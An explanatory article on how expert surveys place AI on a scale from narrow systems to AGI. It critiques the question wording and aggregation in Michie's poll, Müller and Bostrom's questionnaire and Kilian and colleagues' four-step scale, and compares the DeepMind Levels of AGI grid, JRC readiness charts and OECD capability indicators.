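# How experts are asked to place AI on a scale from narrow systems to artificial general intelligence

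## What experts are asked to judge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, at the other end of the scale, performs one task or a small family of tasks. Since the early 1970s, researchers have polled experts on where machines stand between the two, how far they will progress and when they will reach AGI. Policy analysts use the answers. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, opens with the median date from a large survey of experts and goes on to advise US policymakers on planning. But the dates and percentages from these polls depend heavily on what the organisers asked, and their questions have differed considerably.

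### Capability and generality

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a system narrow if it is designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results or playing chess. They contrast it with general-purpose AI, which can handle a variety of tasks, such as producing text and images or performing actions on a computer. A general-purpose system need not do any of these things well. AGI is a more demanding term because it adds a comparison with people, though *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that it has no settled definition, and each survey sets its own threshold.

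The line between narrow and general AI depends on how one counts tasks. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to several jobs in molecular biology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses their definition and classes self-driving cars as narrow. Yet a self-driving car has to recognise objects, anticipate other drivers and choose a path, which people could count as separate tasks or as the single task of driving. Unless a survey's organisers supply a list of tasks, each respondent has to decide alone how to count them.

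Capability is how well a system performs a given task, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can perform at a given level. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has high capability but almost no generality. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. It cannot carry its skill over to similar games, according to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). The later AlphaZero is slightly more general because it plays chess and shogi as well as Go, but it learned by playing more than five million games against itself and still counts as narrow.

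OpenAI's model Astra, released on 3 September 2026, differs from AlphaGo in both generality and capability. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who describes the set of things one can ask a language model to do as "open-ended". Astra's generality is therefore high. Its capability varies by task, so no single value describes it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that the leading systems of that time scored at expert level on many professional and scientific tests but failed at some basic tasks, a pattern they called "jagged". Astra is newer than those systems, but if it fails at something most people can do, its capability at that task is likewise low, however wide its range. Musser illustrates the difference between the two properties with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and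 the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate.

Experts asked to place AI on a single line from narrow to general can give different answers even when they agree about what a system can do. Suppose two researchers agree about every task that Astra can and cannot do. One places it near the top because of the range of requests it can take on, while the other places it near the middle because of its worst failures. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, saw this difficulty when they designed a questionnaire for AI experts. They doubted that anyone could compare intelligence as "more" or "less" along one dimension.

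### Why researchers ask for judgements

Experts are surveyed about where AI stands today because there is no good test for placing any given system on the scale from narrow AI to AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) explains that existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Systems that do not exist yet cannot be tested at all.

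*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010) describes expert elicitation as a structured way to consult experts on a subject where knowledge is insufficient. According to Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014), experts often give their judgements as subjective probability distributions. For example, an expert asked when an event will happen states how likely it is by each of several years, rather than naming a single year.

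The method is older than its use on AGI, and other fields apply it with more care than a web form allows. Knol and colleagues' paper describes a case involving *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that spreads between chicken carcasses during processing. Researchers in the Netherlands wanted to model the spread but had no experimental data for the model's coefficients, so they interviewed 12 experts one at a time. They asked only about quantities that the experts knew well enough to judge. They also included "seed" questions, whose true answers the researchers knew but the experts did not, to check how well each expert judged.

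That check is hard to copy for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to calibrate forecasters. Someone may know a lot about training models and still be poor at predicting when models will match people. Knol and colleagues warn that experts in any field cannot make up knowledge that does not exist yet, and that on some highly uncertain or controversial issues there may be too little expertise for any valid judgement. They see elicitation as a temporary summary of what is known, good enough to act on until better research is available.

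I think the case for elicitation is weaker for the present than for the future.

A survey about today's AI systems is a substitute for better tests that researchers could in principle build, but nobody can yet measure the AI of 2040.

### Now, how far, and when

In a placement question, experts judge where AI stands on a scale, either today or at a later time such as 2030. A date question gives them a level on the scale, and they estimate when AI will reach it or how likely it is to do so by a given year. Both kinds of question raise the issue of whether AI will ever reach that level.

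News about AI often conflates how far AI has progressed towards AGI with when AGI will arrive. According to Musser, OpenAI greeted Astra by saying that AGI may have arrived or become imminent. The first possibility concerns AI's present position on the scale and the second concerns timing, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the other. Two people can agree that AI is halfway to AGI while one expects the rest to take five years and the other expects progress to stall permanently. Sarma and colleagues report this kind of disagreement even among people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

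A survey can ask whether AI will reach a given level as part of asking when it will, as Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire did. In 2012 and 2013 they invited about 550 people from four groups to fill in an online form, and 170 did. One question asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", a term they coined for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". (AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses the same name for a stricter threshold.) For each of three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, respondents picked a year or ticked a box marked "never".

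The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, and for a 90% chance it was 2075. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both figures. This hardly affects the 50% figure, because only seven people answered "never", but 28 people (16.5% of respondents) did so for the 90% question. Counting those 28 answers as later than any named year moves the median to roughly the 60th percentile of the years the others gave. The 2075 figure is therefore the median among respondents who named a year for 90%, a more optimistic group than the whole sample.

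On the same form, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to such machines, and 17.8% of respondents, about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two people ticked "never" when asked by what year the machines would have at least a 10% chance of existing. Unless many of the thirty left that question blank, most of them dismissed every method and still named a year. Perhaps they read the option about methods loosely. Either way, the date question alone would not have shown most of this doubt.

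Other organisers have offered "never" as an answer alongside the dates. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, participants voted on when, at the earliest, machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes that Müller and Bostrom reproduce, 50 went to "never" and another 50 to "more than 50 years". A headline such as "most experts think human-level AI is at least half a century away" would combine the "never" voters, who rejected the question's premise, with those who accepted it but expected a long wait.

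### The parts of a question

Placement questions and date questions have the same five parts, whether or not the organisers spell them out: the systems judged, the time referred to, the scale, the threshold definition (the wording that says what a system must do to count as AGI) and the form of the answer. Here is an invented placement question that states all five:

> Where would you place the most capable AI systems that the public can use on 1 December 2026 on a whole-number scale from 0 to 10? A score of 0 means a system that can perform only one task. A score of 10 means a system that can perform every cognitive task in every office job at least as well as the average person who holds that job.

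| Part | Words in the sample | What the words settle |
|---|---|---|
| Systems judged | "the most capable AI systems that members of the public can use" | Unreleased models do not count, and neither do weaker public ones |
| Time referred to | "on 1 December 2026" | Respondents who answer a month apart still judge the same systems |
| Scale | "from 0 to 10", with a single task at the bottom | There is one line, with eleven positions |
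| Threshold definition | "every cognitive task in every office job at least as well as the average person who holds that job" | Physical work does not count, and the comparison is with ordinary workers, not the best ones |
| Form of the answer | "one whole number" | Respondents cannot say how unsure they are |

Even this question defines 0 and 10 but not 5. A 5 could mean a system that does half of the tasks as well as the average worker, or one that does all of them at a much lower standard. The scale combines capability and generality, and respondents have to decide for themselves how to weigh one against the other.

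To turn the sample into a date question, the organisers keep the threshold, drop the fixed day and ask for the year by which respondents see a 50% chance that some system will score 10. They should also say whether an unreleased model in a company's laboratory would count, since counting it could make the date earlier.

Müller and Bostrom's date question is precise in some places and vague in others. Experts had to answer with three years, each between 2012 and 5000, or "never". Müller and Bostrom also asked them to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption, so they did not have to allow for a war. The scale had only two positions, below the threshold and at it. The threshold caused the most trouble. One expert replied that they could not tell what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to explain "most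 human professions", which could mean most of the occupations on a list or the occupations that most working people have. These two readings can differ greatly, because a few common occupations employ far more people than a long list of rare ones.

Knol and colleagues advise organisers to write questions that can be interpreted in only one way, with enough background for every expert to assume the same circumstances. This is hard in surveys about AGI, partly because the threshold can refer to different kinds of event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. A machine might be able to do an accountant's work years before firms hand the work over, and the economy might not change until later still. An expert could consistently give a different date for each. Sarma and colleagues judge that definitions account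 for much of the disagreement on the surface, but not all of it. The wording around the definition can also affect answers.

### Michie's poll

The earliest known poll on human-level AI asked when it would arrive, as modern surveys do. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* in February 1973. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field had estimated the number of years before a computing system would show "intelligence at adult human level". In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) explained that he could only record samples of subjective opinion because there was no objective basis for prediction, a reason that organisers still give. Müller and Bostrom reproduce the five data points from his graph as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more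 than fifty. These figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people and not percentages. If so, the median answer in the 1972 poll was fifty years, or 2022, which is also the median that Grace (2015) reports in *Michie and overoptimism*. She suspects that the coarse options pushed it later, since someone who had thirty-five years in mind may have rounded up to fifty. Michie's article does not define "adult human level", so nobody can now judge how accurate the answers were. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived with the language models of the time, which would make the median answer almost exactly right. Researchers who think that today's models still fall short would call the same answer too early.

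## A survey that used a four-step scale of capability and generality

Müller and Bostrom's scale had only two positions. A scale with more steps lets experts say how far they expect AI to get, even if they doubt that it will reach the top. The most direct known example is the survey in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey. They asked about four levels of "capability and generality", from AI much like that of the time up to AGI. Kilian, of the National Intelligence University in the United States, began the survey as a master's thesis, and the team published the study in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

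### The four steps

The scale was one of 14 "dimensions" of AI's future, next to others such as how fast AI would advance and who would build it. Each dimension had three or four possible outcomes, or "conditions". Respondents rated how likely each condition was to occur and, separately, what impact it would have on society and security if it did. These are the results for capability and generality:

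| Step | Published definition, in short | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Systems stay about as capable and general as current ones and progress only marginally | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Moderate | Systems become increasingly powerful and generalise across multiple cognitive tasks in a range of fields | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| AI ecology | Interacting systems and agents develop rapidly and reach human and superhuman capability across multiple domains | 0.66 | 0.32 |
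| AGI | A system is as capable and general as humans in all domains, and can improve itself into a superintelligence | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The likelihoods are averages of 79 responses, and the impacts are averages of 42. AI ecology is a variation on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's model of a future in which many specialised AI services do the work that people often imagine a single general agent doing. The AGI step combines human-level ability with repeated self-improvement, so an expert who expects the ability but doubts the self-improvement would have to rate the step lower than they would rate human-level ability alone.

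A high impact score means harm, not just a large effect. A surviving form for these ratings has respondents judge whether each condition would increase or decrease stability, safety or security. In the published results, an AI arms race scores 0.86 and international cooperation 0.13, which makes sense only if low numbers stand for benefits. Respondents therefore saw AGI as the most dangerous of the four steps and AI ecology as the safest, even safer than AI staying at its level at the time.

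Kilian and colleagues approached AI risk research groups, AI companies with safety teams, organisations concerned with existential risk, machine learning researchers, and risk analysts, some of them in defence and intelligence. Respondents' organisations included DeepMind and OpenAI. The team also recruited at conferences and on internet forums. *AI Alternative Futures* (2022), a call for participants, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 27 April, and Kilian also posted a link to the survey in a comment thread. Anyone who found a link could answer, so the 79 responses are not a sample of any defined population of experts.

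Respondents described their own knowledge of AI safety and governance as basic, intermediate or expert. Ratings from people with basic knowledge varied widely, while those from the other two groups were closer to the average. Kilian and colleagues suggest that experience tends to make judgements more moderate. Another possible explanation is that experienced people agreed more about what terms such as "takeoff" meant.

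The paper attributes the smaller number of impact responses to the difficulty of the questions, which called for speculation and value judgements. Another reason may be that Kilian offered a long version of the survey that covered both ratings and a shorter, easier one that covered only likelihood. At least 37 of the likelihood responses have no matching impact response, so the likelihood and impact figures for each step come from partly different groups.

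### Why the likelihoods add to more than 1

The four likelihoods add up to 2.06. They can total more than 1 because the steps can overlap, whereas probabilities should add up to 1 when exactly one of the outcomes will come true. AI could pass through the moderate step on its way to AGI, and an ecology of agents could include an AGI. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that some conditions in the survey are not mutually exclusive, which bothered some participants. They told respondents to rate each condition independently.

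Overlap cannot fully explain the high ratings, because they also occur where the options hardly overlap. For another dimension, respondents rated how likely each of four kinds of developer was to build the first advanced AI. The likelihoods were 0.38 for a coalition of states, 0.60 for a single country, 0.70 for an institution such as a company or university, and 0.31 for an individual. These add up to 1.99, although only one of the four can be first. Some respondents may have ticked "even chance" when they meant that they had no idea, and four such answers add up to 2.

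Dividing each likelihood on the capability scale by 2.06 makes the four add up to 1, with 13% for low, 30% for moderate, 32% for AI ecology and 25% for AGI. These figures would be a forecast only if respondents had treated the steps as mutually exclusive and had overstated all four by the same factor, and there is no evidence that they did either.

The order of the steps is more informative than the numbers, at least where the gaps are large. Respondents clearly found it less plausible that AI would stay at its 2022 level than that it would advance. The order is less informative for AI ecology and moderate, which were only 0.04 apart. Assuming neighbouring answers on the five-label scale are about 0.2 apart, the two steps would have tied if 16 of the 79 respondents had rated AI ecology one label lower.

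### From ratings to scenarios

Kilian and colleagues collected the ratings to build scenarios. They used general morphological analysis, which splits a problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions of each and studies how those conditions combine. Picking one condition from each of the 14 dimensions gives 15,116,544 combinations, too many to examine, so they worked with pairs of conditions.

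One of their examples pairs AGI with a "competitive takeoff", in which AI develops rapidly over months or years while governments and companies pursue it for advantage. Competitive takeoff has an impact of 0.50 and a likelihood of 0.55. To score the pair, they averaged its members:

- Impact: (0.74 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.62, which the paper gives as 0.6
- Likelihood: (0.51 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.53

The result of 0.53 cannot be the probability of AGI with a competitive takeoff. Two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so even if the ratings were true probabilities, the chance of both would be at most 0.51. If the two were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. The same problem affects every pair with unequal likelihood ratings, because their average is always larger than the smaller rating. The pair scores can show which combinations have highly rated parts,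 but not how likely a combination is.

After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 left. The paper mentions 47 conditions, but its results table lists 46, which allow only 981 pairs across different dimensions. They also asked about three speculative routes to superintelligence, such as the internet becoming intelligent by itself. Adding these would bring the number of pairs to 1,119, so they were probably in the pool too.

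The next step was k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into groups so that each point lies close to the average of its group. The algorithm does not work out how many groups there should be. The researchers choose the number, and here they settled on four. They then assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a story around each group:

- *Balancing Act* has low capability, and advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive.
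- *Accelerating Change* has moderate capability, with several blocs of countries competing, and advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years.
- *Shadow Intelligent Networks* has an AI ecology, also in 20 to 40 years.
- *Emergence* has an AGI that a single company or government programme develops within 20 years, in the middle of an arms race.

Each step of the capability scale therefore fell in a different scenario, and AGI was paired with a fast takeoff instead of the competitive one in the worked example. Kilian and colleagues describe *Emergence*, the scenario that includes AGI, as somewhat unlikely, although respondents gave AGI itself a likelihood of 0.51. The arms race scored higher, at 0.67, but other central parts of the scenario scored lower: 0.45 for a fast takeoff, 0.42 for arrival within 20 years and 0.38 for development in a single place. Someone who read only the scenarios could conclude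 that the experts thought AGI unlikely, when they had rated its chances as about even.

Kilian and colleagues can answer much of this criticism by pointing to their purpose. They say they aimed only to outline the breadth of plausible futures, not to predict any technological path, and that the survey was an exercise in ranking. A rough ordering may be enough for that. Morphological analysis is a recognised way to build scenarios, and Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, later combined it with expert consultation to produce five scenarios.

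This defence works for the scenarios but not for everything else in the paper. Kilian and colleagues also report the ratings as percentages, call one of them a "probability", compare the dates with those from earlier surveys and conclude that expectations of powerful AI have risen. These claims about what experts believe require that all respondents understood the ratings in the same way. Kilian later regretted the likelihood questions because they led people to think about probabilities, which would have required more precise questions.

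### The online forms

Several versions of the questionnaire are online, and their differences could change the answers. The question in a Google form for the likelihood ratings was "How capable and general do you expect AI systems to become", with a note in brackets that this meant the upper bound this century. That wording makes the steps mutually exclusive, because AI can have only one upper bound. The question in the paper's appendix is instead about the likelihood of each condition "occurring", which allows several steps to come true in turn.

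The Google form also told respondents to assume that AI is capable of reaching "radically transformative abilities this century", including the ability to improve itself repeatedly. An early version on SurveyMonkey, *Scenario Mapping*, told people to assume for several questions, including those on capability, that transformational AI will happen or has already happened. Anyone who followed that instruction had to rate the low step close to zero. The published average of 0.27 suggests that many respondents ignored the assumption, read it loosely or used a form with a weaker one.

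For those who did follow it, the rating for AGI is conditional. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can become transformative this century, and a 50% chance of AGI if it can. The expert would answer 50% on the form, though their overall probability of AGI this century is only 30%, assuming AGI would count as transformative.

The names and definitions of the upper two steps also changed. On the Google form, the third step is "high narrow", meaning AI that is human-level or superhuman at most tasks, with each system confined to its own domain. *Definitions for Conditions*, a reference document for respondents, has nearly the same wording and adds that the systems are a mix of agents and services. A spreadsheet version of the survey, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, has human to superhuman level "in narrow domains". The published definition of AI ecology drops the restriction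 to single domains and emphasizes systems that interact and adapt. The 0.66 in the results may therefore be largely a rating of high narrow AI rather than of AI ecology as published.

The top step on the Google form is "high general", which ranges from human-level capabilities that generalise across *most* tasks to superintelligence. The published AGI step requires a system to match humans in *all* domains. The form's threshold is easier to reach, so a respondent could rate it as more likely without contradicting themselves.

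Respondents gave their ratings in words, and the Google form attached two conflicting sets of percentages to them, one in the opening instructions and another just above the questions:

| Label | Opening instructions | Above the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely ("somewhat unlikely" in the opening) | 20–40% | 11–40% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 41–60% |
| Likely ("somewhat likely" in the opening) | 60–80% | 61–90% |
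| Very likely | 80–95% | 91–100% |

An expert who puts the chance of AGI at 85% should tick "very likely" according to the opening instructions but "likely" according to the percentages above the questions. If the researchers convert each label to the middle of its range, the same belief becomes 0.875 or 0.755. The difference of 0.12 is three times the gap between AI ecology and moderate. The opening instructions also leave no label for an expert who is 97% sure.

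The percentages above the questions match those in MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit*, a guide for project managers from a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE advises that a probability need not be exact as long as the group estimates all its risks consistently. That is sensible advice for a team working together, but this survey's respondents had no chance to agree on what the labels meant. The spreadsheet lists only MITRE's percentages, while *Scenario Mapping* lists only the set from 5% to 95%.

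With either set, the average for low falls under "unlikely", AGI under "even chance", and moderate and AI ecology under "likely". The published results therefore hold up when stated in words, but their second decimal place is much less reliable.

It is unclear which form each respondent saw. *Request for Assistance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered both the SurveyMonkey and Google versions, so its readers could have answered different questions. They may also have had different periods in mind, since *Scenario Mapping* gave a general timeframe of 2045 to 2100 and the Google form gave 2030 to 2100. Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" at the time and explained that it was a first attempt.

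### Does the scale measure generality?

Better forms would have removed some of this confusion, but the scale itself has two faults. First, the bottom step has no fixed position, because it means AI about as capable and general as "current systems". In 2022 the paper's examples of recent progress were PaLM, a Google language model that could explain its reasoning, the image generator DALL-E 2, and Gato, a DeepMind system that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. If researchers asked experts the same question today, "low" would mean AI as capable as the best models of 2026. A fall in the rating for "low" would not show that experts had become more optimistic about reaching any given level. To make the results comparable, the organisers would have to name the systems or list what they can do.

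The other fault is that the third step describes how AI is organised, not how general it is. A network of agents can be weak or strong, and it can cover a few tasks or nearly all of them. Kilian and colleagues describe *Shadow Intelligent Networks* as a low-capability scenario, even though AI ecology ranks above moderate on their scale and its definition mentions superhuman systems. In an early draft, Kilian listed slow, moderate and fast versions of CAIS among the options for takeoff speed, but cut them because there were too many choices to rank.

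The order of the scale is still a problem if the step is called "high narrow". In the Google form's example, a moderate system can dominate Go and transfer its skills to legal research or accounting, but not to sales. A high narrow system is more capable within its domain but less general. Moving from moderate to high narrow therefore increases capability but reduces generality, which two axes could show but a single line cannot.

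These faults make it hard to place the systems of late 2026 on the scale. OpenAI's Astra is far above the low step as respondents understood it in 2022. It also exceeds the form's description of moderate, since people can ask it for help with both sales and accounting. It does not fit high narrow because it is not confined to one domain. However, a company running many copies of it as cooperating agents would have something close to the published AI ecology.

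Whether Astra belongs on the top step depends on the version of the scale. It has a good claim to the form's top step, "high general", which starts at human-level performance across most tasks. The published top step, AGI, requires that performance in all domains, so one basic task that most people can do and Astra fails is enough to rule it out. By the published definitions, Astra sits between moderate and AGI. An expert who filled in the same form today and took "current systems" literally would have to put Astra on the bottom step.

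## Scales that separate how well a system performs from how widely

To put AI on a single line from narrow to general, someone has to decide how much capability is worth how much generality. Take two invented systems, each scored from 0 to 10 on both properties. A program that plays board games has a capability of 9 and a generality of 1. An office assistant has a capability of 5 and a generality of 8. To rank them, give capability a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and give generality the rest:

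- Game program: 9*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*
- Office assistant: 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 3*w*

The game program ranks higher if *w* is above 7/11, or about 0.64, and lower if it is below. Facts about the two systems do not determine the weight. Experts who place AI on a single line each choose a weight, perhaps without noticing, and readers cannot recover it from their answers. With equal weights, the game program and a system with a capability of 1 and a generality of 9 both score 5.

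A problem with the four-step scale of 2022 is that moving up a step could mean gaining capability while losing generality. Other researchers have treated the two properties separately.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI". All eight of them worked at Google DeepMind. The rows give a system's performance, which is their word for capability, and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. A row for software without AI, such as calculators, sits below these five:

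| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
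| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues placed systems on their scale by their own judgment, without a standard test, and called the placements approximate. Some of their reasoning is loose. For example, they rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, although their definition compares systems with skilled adults, a much harder standard to meet. They also thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users struggled to write prompts that produced its best work. Judges can disagree even about a program that plays one game.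 Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo one level below Superhuman, while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates it superhuman at Go.

General systems are harder to place because their performance varies by task. Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models Emerging AGI.

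A system's rating can depend heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system is superhuman at three out of ten equally important tasks, expert at three, competent at two, emerging at one and worse than an unskilled person at the last. If "most" means more than half, this is an Expert AGI, because it performs at expert level or better on six tasks. If "most" means at least 80%, it is a Competent AGI, and at 90% it is only an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues hesitate to set a number, but they expect the right share to be very high and probably below 100%, since people's abilities also vary across tasks. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be required.

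Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out five levels of generality for AI agents. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing, and based their own levels on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. The grid does have this weakness, since it puts AlphaZero, which plays three board games, in the same column as Stockfish, which plays only chess. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making generality explicit but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified. It adds that the grid has no set procedure for revisions and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems on the grid.

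A September 2025 revision of the paper renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the 2023 examples, and the general column is still empty above Emerging. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026 by 13 authors including Morris and two others from the original team, made a larger change. It proposes testing AI systems and people on the same tasks, covering ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. The score for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms, and the ten scores together form a "cognitive profile".

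This would replace the judgement of eight researchers with measurement, but the percentiles would change in meaning because the human sample is now a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system could draft contracts better than 60% of those adults and still be worse than nearly every lawyer, so it would pass the new median and fail the old one. The standard for breadth is stricter, however, because a system that falls below the median on even one of the ten faculties now has a significant cognitive weakness, whereas the 2023 rule required a system to meet the standard on only "most" tasks.

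The 2026 paper profiles hypothetical systems, and good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including learning and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), so people still rely on personal judgement to assess the newest models. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick tried out Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, a definition close to Competent AGI, and judged that the model "almost" met it. He found that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer through simple errors. This is one person's judgement based on his own challenges, and others could weigh the same gaps differently.

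### Readiness at each layer of generality

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre divided generality into several layers. *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) introduced the method, and *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) updated it and added more technologies. Both papers rate one technology at a time, such as machine translation or facial recognition, and draw a "readiness-vs-generality chart" for each.

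The vertical axis of the chart shows technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA introduced and the EU adapted. At levels 1 to 4, a technology exists only as an idea or in a laboratory. At levels 5 and 6, developers validate and demonstrate it in conditions that resemble real use. At levels 7 to 9, it operates in the real environment, first as a prototype and finally as a system with a proven record.

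The horizontal axis shows layers of generality, each of which includes everything in the previous layer and adds more. Readiness therefore cannot rise from one layer to the next. A robot that is ready to clean a whole house, for example, is also ready to clean the floor. Without this nesting, developers could seem to make broad progress by building a separate narrow product for every niche.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain the idea by contrasting a vacuum cleaner that roams the floor with a robot that also lifts objects and puts them back, cleans vertical surfaces and works around people and pets. The table below splits their example into four layers. The ratings are invented, though the 9 is easy to defend because robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for years.

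| Layer | What the robot has to do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vacuum floors | 9 |
| 2 | Layer 1, and wipe tables and walls | 7 |
| 3 | Layer 2, and lift objects and put them back | 3 |
| 4 | Layer 3, with people and pets in the room | 2 |

On the chart, the readiness of cleaning robots ranges from 2 to 9 depending on the layer, so a question about how ready they are needs to specify which layer it means. The largest drop, from 7 to 3, comes when the robot has to handle objects, which is the main obstacle. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues interpret a steep drop as a sign of a real challenge and consider flatter curves more promising.

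A test from November 2026 suggests that handling objects is the hard part. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Robots with purpose-built software may do better, so the test does not settle the rating for layer 3, but it gives no reason to raise it.

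The ratings in the charts are based on scientific and industrial literature, not on tests of the technologies. A panel of specialists then reviewed the ratings. The 2022 edition calls this panel independent, but one of its members, Carlos Monserrat, is also one of the edition's nine authors. Ten of the roughly fifteen panellists worked at the Universitat Politècnica de València, as did three of the authors. This does not make the ratings wrong, but a panel with fewer ties to the authors would have been a better check.

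Judges can also disagree about the order of the layers. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that more than one order is often sensible. If another panel made "people and pets in the room" the second layer, the biggest drop might appear there. The two panels would agree about the simplest robot and the most general one, but draw different curves between them.

In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that high readiness was within reach for technologies with low generality but not yet for more general ones. Readiness levels are useful for planning, but they measure more than capability, because the top levels require tests, certification and use in the real world. A robot could clean a house as well as a person does and stay at level 7 because no regulator had approved it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by rating what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

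### The OECD's nine ability scales

Both of these methods sum up a system's performance in one value, at least within a column or layer. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, instead uses a separate scale for each of nine abilities. Three concern the physical world: vision, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence. The other six are creativity, language, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition combined with critical thinking, and knowledge combined with learning and memory.

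Each scale has five levels that rise towards full human equivalence, with the abilities hardest for AI near the top. There is no axis for generality, but readers can judge it by how many of the scales AI has climbed.

The nine OECD ratings can show how general a system is only if the same system is behind all of them. But the OECD rates the state of the art, and the best system for language may not be the best for handling objects. Suppose one system has reached level 4 in language and level 1 in everything else, while a robot has reached level 4 in manipulation and level 1 in everything else. A profile of the state of the art would show level 4 on both scales, although no single system could do both well. The ratings therefore describe how far the field has come across human abilities rather than how general any one system is.

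A level describes what AI can do "accurately and consistently", according to the OECD. A model that solves a hard type of problem in seven out of ten attempts has shown some ability but not consistency. A judge who looks for a system's best performance would rate it higher than one who looks for what users can rely on.

The OECD developed the scales over five years with AI researchers and psychologists. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report behind them, and another 25 reviewed those chapters. By comparison, only eight people filled in Google DeepMind's grid. But the OECD levels have no common unit like a percentile. Level 3 in language and level 3 in vision each have their own description and may not be equally far from human performance, so an average of the nine ratings would mean little.

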